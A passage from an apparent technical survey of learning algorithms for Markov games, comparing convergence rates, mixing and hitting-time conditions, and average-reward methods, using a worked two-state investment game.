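| Bounded hitting times | Fails | Holds, with $L=1$ |
| Irreducible and aperiodic under deterministic pairs | Fails | Fails |
| Uniform mixing | Holds, with factor 3/4 | Fails, with factor 1 |
| Finite mismatch coefficient | Fails | Holds, and equals 1 |

Under uniform play, the investment game moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 1/3 and back with probability 1/4, so it is irreducible. If nobody invests in state 0, play never reaches state 1 from there, so the hitting time is infinite. The long-run share of steps in state 1 is then 0, compared with 8/11 when both players invest, so the mismatch coefficient is also infinite.

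Mixing still holds. Let $x$ be the chance of moving from state 0 to state 1, which lies between 0 and 2/3. If two runs differ by $\delta$ in their probability of being in state 1, then after one more step they differ by

$$\left|\tfrac34 - x\right|\delta \le \tfrac34\,\delta.$$

The factor is largest when nobody invests. The run then forgets its starting state quickly, but only because it settles in state 0 for good. Mixing guarantees that the start stops mattering, not that play keeps visiting every state. (Zhang and Mu also require each profile's Markov chain to be "ergodic", which textbooks often take to include irreducibility. Their theorem excludes the investment game in any case, because of the mismatch coefficient.)

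Bounded hitting times imply a finite mismatch coefficient. The average time between visits to a state is at most $L+1$. Since this average is one over the state's long-run frequency, every frequency is at least $1/(L+1)$ and no ratio of frequencies exceeds $L+1$. In a finite game, hitting times are bounded exactly when every deterministic pair is irreducible, so Chen and colleagues' condition adds only aperiodicity to Zhang's. They use aperiodicity to show that the run approaches its long-run distribution at a uniform speed. Zhang's proof doesn't require this convergence because it tracks each state from one visit to the next.

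### Repairing coverage

Restarts can turn the investment game into one with bounded hitting times. Suppose that after each step play restarts with probability 0.1, in either state with equal chance. Even if nobody invests, the game then moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.05, so the average wait is 20 steps. The average wait to go from state 1 to state 0 is under four steps. Hence $L = 20$, and the long-run share of state 1 ranges from 0.154 to 0.703 depending on the policies. The mismatch coefficient falls from infinity to about 4.6. Restarting only in state 0 would not bound the hitting times, because play could still stay there forever.

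The restarts also make the players less patient. If a player discounts by $\gamma'$ and play restarts with probability $\zeta$, the value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma'(1-\zeta)V(s') + \gamma'\zeta V(\rho)\big].$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The effective discount factor is therefore the weight on the next state, $\gamma'(1-\zeta)$. To keep the incentives of the game with discount factor 0.8 while restarting one step in ten, the players should use $\gamma' = 8/9$.

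When restarts are impossible, the players can explore instead. If both take a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon$, the game leaves state 0 with probability at least $\varepsilon/3$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the players may wait 300 steps for state 1, and the wait grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. D'Andrea and Light can accept this because their regret weights each state by its share of the steps, so errors in a rarely visited state add little to it. A bound on the duality gap at the worst state must hold however rarely that state is visited.

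### Zhang's local games

Zhang breaks a discounted zero-sum game into one matrix game per state. Let $w(s)$ be an estimate of the equilibrium value of state $s$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it lies between 0 and 1. The local game at $s$ gives player 1 the payoff

$$M_s(w)_{ab} = (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,w(s')$$

when the players choose $a$ and $b$. If $w$ were exactly right, solving every local game would solve the whole game.

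Two things can go wrong. The policies may be poor in some local game, which $\Delta$ measures as the largest local duality gap. Or $w(s)$ may differ from the value of the local game that $w$ itself defines, by at most $R$ over all states. Suppose player 1 deviates for one step and then receives $w$. The result exceeds $w(s)$ by at most $\Delta + R$. Deviating for longer adds at most $\gamma(\Delta+R)$, then $\gamma^2(\Delta+R)$, and so on, which totals $(\Delta+R)/(1-\gamma)$. The same argument for player 2 doubles the figure, and undoing the rescaling divides it by $1-\gamma$ again:

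$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) \le \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\Delta + R).$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 20,000 and totals can reach 100. To guarantee a gap below 1, the two local errors must add up to less than 0.00005.

### Learning the local games from one run

The players need to shrink $\Delta$ and $R$ together, but improving the policies changes the estimates of $w$, and changing $w$ changes the games the players are learning. Zhang's method divides the run into stretches called covers and keeps $w$ fixed during each one. A cover ends once every state has supplied at least one transition, so even rarely visited states get at least one policy update before their local games change.

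Each step in state $s_t$ supplies a sample of the local payoff,

$$Y_t = (1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma w(s_{t+1}),$$

whose mean, given the actions, is the matching entry of $M_{s_t}(w)$. Each player subtracts $w(s_t)$, which reduces the range without changing the comparison between actions, and divides by the probability of the action they took, as in REINFORCE, to get an unbiased estimate of how good each action is. The players see the states, their own actions and their own payoffs, but not each other's actions.

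Following these estimates directly would make the players spiral outwards even in matching pennies, as plain gradient steps do. A pull of strength $\lambda$ towards equal probabilities changes the growth factor of the squared distance from equilibrium, which is $1+16\alpha^2$ for steps of size $\alpha$, to

$$(1-\alpha\lambda)^2 + 16\alpha^2,$$

which is below 1 if $\alpha < 2\lambda/(16+\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the steps have to be smaller than about 0.0125. In games whose equilibrium is not at equal probabilities, the pull also moves the players' resting point away from it. Both the pull and the steps must therefore shrink over time.

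In Zhang's algorithm, the pull comes from a log barrier, the function $-\sum_a\log\pi(a)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches 0. A number $\tau$, called the temperature, sets its strength. The barrier also prevents one noisy sample of a rare action from causing a large jump in that action's probability. An action with probability $p$ produces estimates of size $1/p$ when a player takes it, but the barrier's curvature scales the response by $p^2$, so the probability moves by an amount proportional to $p$. A small lower limit on every probability maintains some exploration.

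While the policies learn, the players also keep a running average at each state:

$$z(s_t) \leftarrow (1-\kappa)z(s_t) + \kappa Y_t.$$

This average tracks what the current policies earn in the local game. Once they are close to equilibrium there, it is close to the local game's value. At the end of each cover, $w$ moves towards $z$ in small steps of limited size:

$$w \leftarrow w + \beta\,\mathrm{clip}(z-w,\,-\tau,\,\tau),$$

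where clip cuts off each entry at $\pm\tau$. No value can therefore move by more than $\beta\tau$ at once, even if the estimate is still badly wrong.

Earlier methods, including the one by Cai and colleagues, use the same estimates to average out noise and to define the local games. These estimates should be updated quickly for averaging out noise but slowly for defining the games. Zhang's method can update $z$ quickly because only $w$ enters the local games.

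The temperature then falls a little, and more slowly when $z$ and $w$ are far apart, which gives the values time to catch up. A value far from its target moves $\beta\tau$ towards it, but the target may move away by up to $\gamma\beta\tau$, so the net progress per cover can be as little as $(1-\gamma)\beta\tau$. The schedule for $\tau$ contains a factor that allows for this.

For small $\tau$ the learning rates are powers of the temperature:

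| Quantity | When it changes | Rate | Effect of halving $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running averages $z$ | At each visit | $\kappa \propto \tau^2$ | 4 times slower |
| Policies | At each visit | $\alpha \propto \tau^3$ | 8 times slower |
| Values $w$ | At the end of a cover | $\beta \propto \tau^4$ | 16 times slower |

Each player can infer the other's payoff by changing the sign of their own, so both compute $z$, $w$ and $\tau$ from the same states and payoffs. Their estimates therefore stay identical without communication. They need to know $\gamma$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not $L$ or how long they will play.

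### The $t^{-1/4}$ bound

The rate follows from counting covers. Each cover lowers the temperature by a fraction of order $\tau^4$, so reaching temperature $\tau$ takes about $\tau^{-4}$ covers. A cover lasts about $L+1$ steps, up to logarithms, and the duality gap is proportional to $\tau$. After $t$ steps the gap is therefore of order $(L/t)^{1/4}$. In full, for $A$ and $B$ actions, Zhang proves that with high probability, at all steps simultaneously,

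$$\mathrm{Gap}(x_t,y_t) \le C_t\,\frac{A+B}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}}\left(\frac{L+1}{t+1}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C_t$ collects the constants and logarithmic factors. The number of states appears only in the logarithms and through $L$.

The assumption limits average travel times to $L$ under fixed policies, but learners keep changing theirs. Zhang extends the bound to changing policies by treating the two players as a single controller trying to avoid a state for as long as possible. Some fixed deterministic policy is best for that controller, so no changing sequence of policies can take longer than $L$ on average to reach the state.

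Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $L+1$. The discount factor has a much larger effect. Going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies the bound by about 178, and compensating for that takes a billion times as many steps. Part of this increase arises because the totals themselves grow tenfold. If the gap is measured as a share of the largest possible total, compensating takes 100,000 times as many steps.

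If each player has two actions, $L=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C_t$ is set to 1, the bound is $1295\,t^{-1/4}$. No gap in such a game can exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative for the first 280 million steps. It falls to 1 after about $2.8\times10^{12}$ steps. Actual play may well converge much sooner. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but I would not use it to plan an experiment.

Zhang also gives a sharper bound for games where play moves between states quickly relative to the players' horizon, meaning that $L+1$ is below $1/(1-\gamma)$. The values of different states can't differ much in these games, because play soon gets from one to the other. For a fixed number of actions and $\gamma$ close to 1, the bound grows as $((L+1)/(1-\gamma))^{5/4}$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$.

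The exponent itself cannot be improved much. Zhang cites a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$, in a mean-square sense, for one-state games in which independent learners see only their own payoffs. Faster rates are possible if the players can see each other's actions.

The theorem doesn't cover a zero-sum game with the investment game's transitions. Zhang's lower limit on the probabilities would still produce occasional investments, but that limit shrinks in proportion to $\tau$, so the wait for state 1 could grow as $1/\tau$. Multiplying that wait by the $\tau^{-4}$ covers gives $\tau^{-5}$ steps. This rough count suggests that the error shrinks as $t^{-1/5}$ for these transitions, and more slowly if reaching a state requires several exploratory moves in a row.

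### Three earlier results

The same problem had slower solutions, which differ in the policies they cover as well as in their rates.

| | Policies covered | Guarantee | Condition on the game | Gap after $t$ steps | Steps needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Final policies | High probability | Bounded hitting times, with a known bound | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |
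| Cai and colleagues | Policies in use at every step | High probability, all steps together | Bounded hitting times | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$, any $\nu>0$ | Over 512 times as many |
| Chen and colleagues | Final policies | Expected gap, averaged over starting states | Irreducible and aperiodic under deterministic pairs | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |
| Zhang | Policies in use at every step | High probability, all steps together | Bounded hitting times | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |

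Wei and colleagues divide the run into long batches of steps that serve part of the purpose of episodes. The players keep their policies fixed during a batch, estimate the local payoffs in every state, and then update all states at once. The next batch starts from whatever state play has reached. For estimates accurate to $\varepsilon$, the batch length must grow as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and in proportion to the longest travel time, so the players need a bound on that time and must agree on when to update.

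In their optimistic update, each player takes a gradient step, then a provisional second step in the same direction, using the current gradient as a forecast of the next. The player then plays the resulting policy with a little exploration. This stops the spiralling without a permanent pull towards equal probabilities. The method needs about $1/\xi$ updates to bring the average squared distance from equilibrium down to $\xi$, with batches of about $1/\xi^3$ steps, or $1/\xi^4$ steps in all. The distance and the gap therefore both shrink as $t^{-1/8}$. The guarantee applies to the final policies before the provisional step and the exploration. The constants are severe. With two states and $\gamma=0.99$, the largest step size the theorem allows is about $7\times10^{-10}$, and the bound on the number of updates grows as the inverse fourth power of the step size.

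Cai and colleagues removed the batches and the need to know $L$. In their method, the players update the current state's policy and value after every step, and an entropy term replaces Zhang's barrier. The $\nu$ in their rate can be arbitrarily small, but the bound contains the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$. With $L=10$, this factor is 1,000 at $\nu=1$ and $10^{12}$ at $\nu=0.1$. If we count only this factor, the better exponent at $\nu=0.1$ gives a smaller bound than $\nu=1$ only after about $10^{910}$ steps.

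Chen and colleagues analyse an older idea, in which each player moves gradually towards a smoothed best response to the opponent. Each player estimates what each of its own actions earns, and a softmax rule turns the estimates into probabilities that favour better actions. The players learn the local games in an inner loop, with the values held fixed, and then update the values in an outer loop. Each player keeps separate values, so the two players' values need not cancel and the local games are not exactly zero-sum during learning. Chen and colleagues therefore have to track this discrepancy in their proof and show that it shrinks.

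Softmax alone explores too little because accuracy requires a low temperature, which can make bad actions extremely rare. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the guaranteed minimum probability of an action is about $2\times10^{-9}$ at temperature 1 and $10^{-87}$ at temperature 0.1. The resulting bound on the number of steps is exponential in the inverse of the target accuracy $\eta$. Playing a uniformly random action with probability equal to the temperature reduces this bound to order $\eta^{-8}$. The players set their step sizes in advance for a chosen accuracy, so they can't improve on that accuracy just by running the method longer.

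### When the opponent follows another rule

All four rates assume that both players use the same algorithm. In 2001, Bowling and Veloso proposed that if the opponent's policy converges to a stationary one, the learner should also be required to converge to a best response to it. They called this requirement rationality, which is a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in game theory.

In matching pennies, suppose the opponent settles on playing heads with probability 0.6. A player who learns to play heads every time wins an average of 0.2 per round, while one who keeps to the equilibrium policy averages zero. Methods that always converge to the equilibrium policy are safe, but they are not rational in this sense because they never exploit a weak opponent.

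Wei and colleagues show that rationality against an exactly stationary opponent follows from convergence with little extra argument. They replace the opponent with a dummy that has only one action in each state, and average the payoffs and transitions over the opponent's real policy. A learner who never sees the opponent's actions behaves identically in both games. Because the dummy has no choices, it can count as following the same algorithm, so the convergence theorem applies. At an equilibrium of the dummy game, the learner is playing a best response in the original game.

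Chen and colleagues obtain a bound of order $\eta^{-8}$ steps in the same way, and note that it is not tight, since a learner facing a stationary opponent has an ordinary single-player problem. Zhang allows the opponent to use any rule and converge at any speed, and proves that the learner's payoff against the limiting policy still approaches the best possible almost surely. No convergence rate is possible in this setting, because the opponent may take arbitrarily long to settle.

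None of this covers an opponent whose play never settles. Wei and colleagues point out that guaranteeing a learner no regret against every opponent is computationally hard in Markov games.

### Why the proofs need zero-sum payoffs

These four last-iterate theorems apply only to two-player zero-sum games, and the restriction is hard to remove. All equilibria of a zero-sum local game have the same value, so the estimates have a single value to converge to. The investment game is not zero-sum, and at $\gamma=0.8$ the value of state 0 to player 1 is 0.5, 1.25 or 2, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

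Zero-sum payoffs also make the pull towards equal probabilities effective. When the two players' movements are added, the contributions from their payoffs cancel, so even a weak pull brings the players together. Near the investment game's mixed equilibrium, the payoffs reinforce each other and drive the players apart, and a weak pull would not hold them there. D'Andrea and Light's actor–critic still has a guarantee for general-sum games on a single run, but it concerns the distribution of play and allows the policies to keep changing.

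## Learning for the long-run average payoff

Robots that share a warehouse may interact for months without a natural restart, and their owners may have no reason to value this week's deliveries above next month's. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, cite such robots and communication networks as cases where the long-run average suits the task better than a discounted total. Zhang and Mu add cases in which the players act very often. At an interest rate of 5% a year and one action per second, $1-\gamma$ is about $1.5\times10^{-9}$, so any error bound that contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ is too large to be useful.

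The payoffs from any finite number of initial steps don't affect the long-run average. Suppose the players in the investment game start in state 0, never invest during the first million steps, and always invest in state 0 afterwards. Each still has a long-run average of $13/22 \approx 0.591$, the same as if they had invested from the start, although the delay reduced each player's total payoff by about 591,000 units. A fast learner and a slow one can therefore have the same long-run average, so a useful theorem also needs a convergence rate or a bound on the payoff lost while learning.

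If policies depend on the past, the average payoff may never converge. For example, payoffs of 1 and 0 in alternating blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on make the average oscillate between about $2/3$ and $1/3$ forever. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) describes the usual remedies, scoring play by the lower or the upper limit of the average, and notes that neither gives players a natural horizon to plan for. Most learning results avoid these problems by assuming ergodicity and stationary policies.

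### The bias function

The average says nothing about which state is better to be in, but a player needs to know this to choose an action. The bias function supplies it. For a stationary profile $\pi$ with long-run average $V_i(\pi)$, it adds up how far payoffs run above or below the average after a start in $s$:

$$h_i(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_i(s_t,a_t) - V_i(\pi) \,\big|\, s_0=s\big].$$

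In a game that alternates between two states, the partial sums keep oscillating, and one takes their average instead. Separating the first step from the rest gives the average-payoff Bellman equation,

$$V_i(\pi) + h_i(s) = r_{i,\pi}(s) + \sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,h_i(s').$$

If both players invest in state 0 of the investment game, the equations for the two states are

$$V + h(1) = 1 + \tfrac14 h(0) + \tfrac34 h(1), \qquad V + h(0) = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 h(0) + \tfrac23 h(1).$$

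Subtracting one equation from the other gives $h(1)-h(0) = 18/11 \approx 1.64$, and the first equation then gives $V = 13/22$. A run that starts in state 1 has the same long-run average as one that starts in state 0, but it collects 1.64 units more in total. Investing raises the chance of reaching state 1 by $1/3$, which is worth 0.545, and lowers the current payoff by 0.5, so neither player wants to stop investing.

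For a player choosing a best response, the right-hand side becomes a maximum over that player's actions. In a zero-sum game it becomes the value of a matrix game in each state, as Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, write it:

$$V^* + h(s) = \mathrm{val}\Big\{r(s,\cdot,\cdot) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\cdot,\cdot)\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

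### Why the discounted argument fails

In a discounted game, one can find the values by guessing them, applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Without discounting, this bound is 1, so the error may not shrink. For example, if a guess for $h$ is too high by 5 in every state, the next guess will be too, because adding a constant to $h$ changes both sides of the equation equally.

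For a fixed profile in an ergodic game, $h$ is unique up to this constant. The equations for best play can have solutions that differ by more than a constant. Suppose a single player can stay in either of two states for a payoff of 0 or move to the other for a payoff of $-1$. The best average is 0, and any $h$ whose two values differ by at most 1 solves the equation. This is a counterexample to the statement by Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues that $h$ is unique up to a constant whenever the player can always reach every state in bounded expected time. Their learning method needs only a solution with a small span, which is the gap between its largest and smallest values.

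One way to recover a contraction is to measure errors by their span, which ignores constants. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, note that this requires an extra condition on the transitions, called minorisation. There must be a distribution $\nu$ and a number $m>0$ such that

$$P(s'\mid s,a) \ge m\,\nu(s') \quad\text{for all } s, a \text{ and } s'.$$

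A share $m$ of the next-state probability is then the same for all current states and actions. This share cancels when we compare two states, so each round multiplies the span of the error by at most $1-m$. A restart with probability $\zeta$ has this effect, with $m=\zeta$ and $\nu$ equal to the starting distribution.

The investment game moves to state 0 with probability at least $1/4$ from either state, so $m=1/4$ and the factor is at most $3/4$. When both players invest, the factor is only $1/12$. Starting from $h=0$, the first three estimates of $h(1)-h(0)$ are 1.5, 1.625 and 1.6354, and the true value is 1.6364. Both values keep rising by about 0.591 per round, so practical methods subtract a reference value each time.

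*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses this contraction for games with so many similar players that each responds only to the distribution of the others' states. An entropy bonus keeps each player's policy random. If the bonus is large enough and the transitions depend weakly enough on the population, the equilibrium distribution is unique and a simple iteration converges to it geometrically. For a fixed population, the mean squared error of the learned action values falls in inverse proportion to the number of learning iterations. But each learning iteration queries a simulator at every state and action, so the result does not cover players who learn from a single run.

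### Zhang and Mu's policy gradient

Zhang and Mu build a gradient method from the same ideas. They first define the advantage of a joint action $a$ in state $s$ as the sum in the bias function, but with $a$ as the first action. Uniform mixing keeps this sum finite. With a mixing factor of $e^{-1/\tau}$ and payoffs of at most $M$ in size,

$$|\mathrm{adv}_i^\pi(s,a)| \le \frac{2M}{1-e^{-1/\tau}}.$$

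For the investment game's factor of $3/4$ and $M=1$, the bound is 8, while the actual advantages when both players invest are below 1.8 in absolute value. Without mixing, two runs could settle in parts of the state space with different average payoffs, and the difference between their total payoffs would grow without bound.

Let $\overline{\mathrm{adv}}_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ be the advantage of player $i$'s own action, averaged over what the others do. The slope of player $i$'s long-run average is then

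$$\frac{\partial V_i(\pi)}{\partial \pi_i(a_i\mid s)} = p_\pi(s)\,\overline{\mathrm{adv}}_i^\pi(s,a_i),$$

where $p_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of steps in $s$. To prove this, differentiate the Bellman equation and average over $p_\pi$. The derivatives of the bias on the two sides then cancel, because $p_\pi$ stays the same after one more step of play.

The formula is easy to check when player 2 always invests in state 0, player 1 invests there with probability $p$, and nobody invests in state 1. Player 1's average is

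$$V_1(p) = \frac{4+2.5p}{7+4p},$$

whose slope at $p=1$ is $1.5/121 = 0.0124$. The formula gives the share of steps in state 0, $3/11$, times the net benefit of investing, $0.545-0.5$, which is also 0.0124.

Gradient dominance holds here as it does in random-stopping games, except that the mismatch coefficient $C$ is computed from long-run visit frequencies. First-order stationary profiles are therefore again Nash equilibria. Zhang and Mu state the inequality separately for each deviation, with the slope toward that deviation on the right-hand side. When $C>1$, this version fails for deviations that do worse in every state, but the version with the largest slope over all deviations on the right-hand side is enough for the equilibrium result.

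### Estimating the gradient from payoffs alone

The players don't know the advantages, so they estimate the gradient by experimenting with their policies. In period $n$, each player:

1. draws a random direction $z$ and shifts their policy by a small distance $\delta_n$ in that direction, with a correction that keeps all probabilities valid;
2. holds the shifted policy for $T_n$ steps, so that the state distribution comes close to its long-run form;
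3. takes the next payoff $\hat V$ as an estimate of the long-run average;
4. adds $\alpha_n (d/\delta_n)\hat V z$ to a running sum, where $d$ is the number of free probabilities in the policy, and turns the sum into a new policy.

With one free probability $p$, $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The mean estimate is then $\big(V(p+\delta)-V(p-\delta)\big)/2\delta$, which is close to the slope of $V$ at $p$. Players don't need to see anyone else's actions or payoffs, but they have to change policies at the same times.

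The estimates are very noisy. In the example where player 2 always invests, with $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the slope is about 0.019. Even if player 1 knew the long-run averages exactly, the two possible estimates of this slope would be 5.85 and $-5.81$. If player 1 used single payoffs instead of the averages, it would need about 200,000 estimates to bring the standard error down to the size of the slope. The method also discards all the payoffs received during the $T_n$ steps of waiting.

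Zhang and Mu suggest $\alpha_n$ of order $1/n$, $\delta_n$ of order $n^{-1/3}$ and a waiting time of $T_n=\sqrt n$. A million steps of play then contain about 13,000 policy updates. If the players know $\tau$, the waiting time can grow as slowly as $\log n$.

### What the stability conditions rule out

The policies in use converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if the game meets two global versions of the stability condition for random-stopping games. As before, $v(\pi)$ collects the players' gradients.

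- Every Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ must be globally neutrally stable, meaning that $\langle v(\pi),\pi-\pi^*\rangle \le 0$ for every profile $\pi$. From anywhere, the players' combined gradients never point away from $\pi^*$.
- At least one equilibrium must be globally variationally stable, meaning that the inequality is also strict except when $\pi$ is itself an equilibrium. From everywhere else, the gradients point at least partly towards $\pi^*$.

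A game with two strict equilibria can't satisfy the first condition. At one equilibrium, moving towards the other causes a first-order loss, so the gradients point away from the other. The condition therefore excludes even the simple game in which two drivers choose which side of the road to use.

Matching pennies fails the second condition because its gradients are always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, pointing neither toward it nor away from it. In their abstract, Zhang and Mu list monotone games among those the theorem covers, but matching pennies is monotone and fails the condition. Their corollary correctly requires strict monotonicity, and they leave zero-sum games as an open question.

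The investment game meets both conditions under the long-run average. If nobody invests in state 1, each player does better by investing in state 0, whatever the other does there, and the gradients lead both to invest. Mistakes in state 1 can reverse the incentive in state 0, but the gradient that corrects those mistakes is strong enough that the inequality still holds. The theorem still excludes the game because its mismatch coefficient is infinite.

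Zhang and Mu give no convergence rate. They also leave open whether learners who start close to an equilibrium are likely to reach it when the global conditions fail. Giannou and colleagues proved a local result of this kind for random-stopping games.

### Potential games and separate states

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a convergence rate for Markov potential games in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games*. They assume that under every policy profile, play can reach any state from any other and is aperiodic. With exact gradients, independent policy gradient then finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. The guarantee applies to the best profile found during those updates, which may not be the last.

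The main difficulty was to show that gradients change smoothly with the policies. In the discounted case, the bound on how fast they can change contains $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which becomes infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a bound based on how quickly the starting state stops affecting play. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward MDPs* (Kumar, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty for a single learner and proves that policy gradient approaches the best average with an error of order $1/T$ after $T$ updates.

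In Cheng and colleagues' method, players who have to estimate gradients hold their policies fixed for a stretch of a single run. They first estimate the average payoff, then divide the rest of the stretch into short blocks. In each block, a player adds up payoffs minus the estimated average and credits the total to the block's first action. Because later payoffs barely depend on that action, the block length only needs to grow logarithmically as the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The method needs order $1/\varepsilon^5$ steps, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 32 times as many. The bound also contains the seventh power of the number of states.

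Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, allows any payoffs but restricts the transitions. Each player has a private state, such as the battery level of a device, that only their own actions affect, so in the long run the players' states are independent of each other. Payoffs may still depend on everyone's states and actions. A player's policy can be described by the share of steps they spend on each pair of private state and action, and their average payoff is linear in those shares. The stochastic game thus becomes a one-shot game in which each player chooses a list of shares.

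The players don't know their transition probabilities, so they don't know which lists are feasible. Each player keeps a set of plausible probabilities and revises it only when the number of visits to some state–action pair reaches a power of two. The players update their policies at every step, without the waiting periods or shared signals of earlier methods for these games. With high probability, a player's average regret against any fixed stationary policy is of order $T^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, so play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium.

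The bound depends on how long each player takes to visit all of their own states. With ten players and five private states each, there are 50 private states but almost ten million joint states. If the one-shot game is also variationally stable, the policies in use converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, but this result gives no convergence rate.

### Playing against an arbitrary opponent

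All of these methods assume that every player follows the same kind of algorithm. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, dropped this assumption for two-player zero-sum games. Their learner controls player 1 on a single run of $T$ steps and sees the states, the payoffs and both players' actions. The opponent may use the whole history and change policy at any time. The learner's regret is

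$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^* - r(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the game under the long-run average. This benchmark is a fixed number, so nobody has to work out how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

Wei, Hong and Lu use two conditions that prevent the opponent from trapping the learner in a bad state. The stronger condition is the bound $D$ on hitting times from the discounted theorems. The weaker one requires only that, against every stationary policy of the opponent, the learner can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. A zero-sum game with the investment game's transitions violates the stronger condition but satisfies the weaker one with $D=4$. The learner can reach state 1 within three steps on average by investing alone, and the return takes four.

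Their algorithm, UCSG, works in phases. At the start of each phase, the learner lists all games consistent with the data so far, picks the most favourable one, and computes a policy that does well there against the most hostile opponent. The learner follows this policy until the count for some state and pair of actions has doubled. With high probability, and ignoring logarithms, the regret for $S$ states and $A$ pairs of actions is of order

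$$D^3S^5A + DS\sqrt{AT} \quad\text{or}\quad \sqrt[3]{DS^2AT^2}$$

under the stronger and weaker condition respectively. Once $T$ is large, cutting the regret per step to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps under the first bound and 1,000 times as many under the second.

The slower rate comes from approximating the endless game by games of fixed length. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues avoided this by working directly with the average-payoff Bellman equation. Their learner, like that of Yueh and colleagues, draws a possible game from its current beliefs and plays that game's solution, but play never restarts between draws. Under the weaker condition, the expected regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, where $H$ is a known bound on the span of the bias function. This expectation averages over the games that the initial beliefs allow. The learner must know the payoffs in advance.

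For two states, four pairs of actions, $H=4$ and payoffs with a range of 1, the full bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 4.3 million steps. It guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 per step after about 550 million steps.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

Even small errors in the transition probabilities can matter over a long run. In a distributionally robust game, each player therefore judges a strategy profile by the worst transition probabilities in some set. Roch and Wang study such games under the long-run average payoff.

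Suppose the chance of staying in state 1 of the investment game could be anywhere from $1/2$ to $3/4$. Both players prefer state 1, so both plan for the worst case, $1/2$. If both invest, each has a worst-case average of 0.357, but a player who stops investing gets 0.4. So joint investment is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for one player to invest alone.

In a zero-sum game, the transition probabilities that are worst for one player are usually best for the other. When each player assumes their own worst case, the two evaluate the same profile with different probabilities. Their worst-case payoffs then no longer add up to zero, and the usual minimax theorem fails, even with discounting. For the long-run average payoff, Roch and Wang also construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no stationary robust equilibrium, because a small policy change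 can shift where the worst-case transitions trap play.

A stationary equilibrium provably exists if play can reach every state from every other under every deterministic strategy profile and all the transition probabilities in the set. It also exists under a weaker condition that allows several separate groups of recurring states. One algorithm converges to an equilibrium but needs extra assumptions and a way to solve a one-shot game in each state. A second algorithm needs neither because it minimises the error in the Bellman equations, but it may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

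The bias span of the estimated game may be a poor guide to how hard the robust problem is. For a single player, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the spans of the original and robust problems can vary independently.

### The average on a single run

The long-run average in all these results is an expectation over possible runs, but a deployed agent has only one run. The average payoff in that run can differ from the expectation if play can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe branch, which gives a payoff of 0.4 at every step, and a gamble. The gamble leads with equal chance to a branch that gives 1 at every step or to one that gives 0 at every step.

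| Choice | Expected average | Average on one run |
|---|---|---|
| Safe branch | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gamble | 0.5 | 1 or 0, with equal chance |

The gamble has the higher expected average, although no single run of it averages 0.5. It may be the right choice for the owner of a thousand such agents, but someone who depends on one agent may prefer the safe branch. If play returned to the start with probability 0.001 after each step, almost every run of the gamble would reach both of its outcomes repeatedly and average 0.5.

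Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, show that the difference between one run's average payoff and the expected payoff at a single late step disappears in the long run when a fixed policy has a single group of recurring states and play does not cycle through them with a fixed period. The condition about cycles is needed because they use the expected payoff at a single step. For the expected average, which we use here, a single recurring group is enough. In an ergodic game, almost every run under a fixed stationary profile therefore has a long-run average equal to the expected average.

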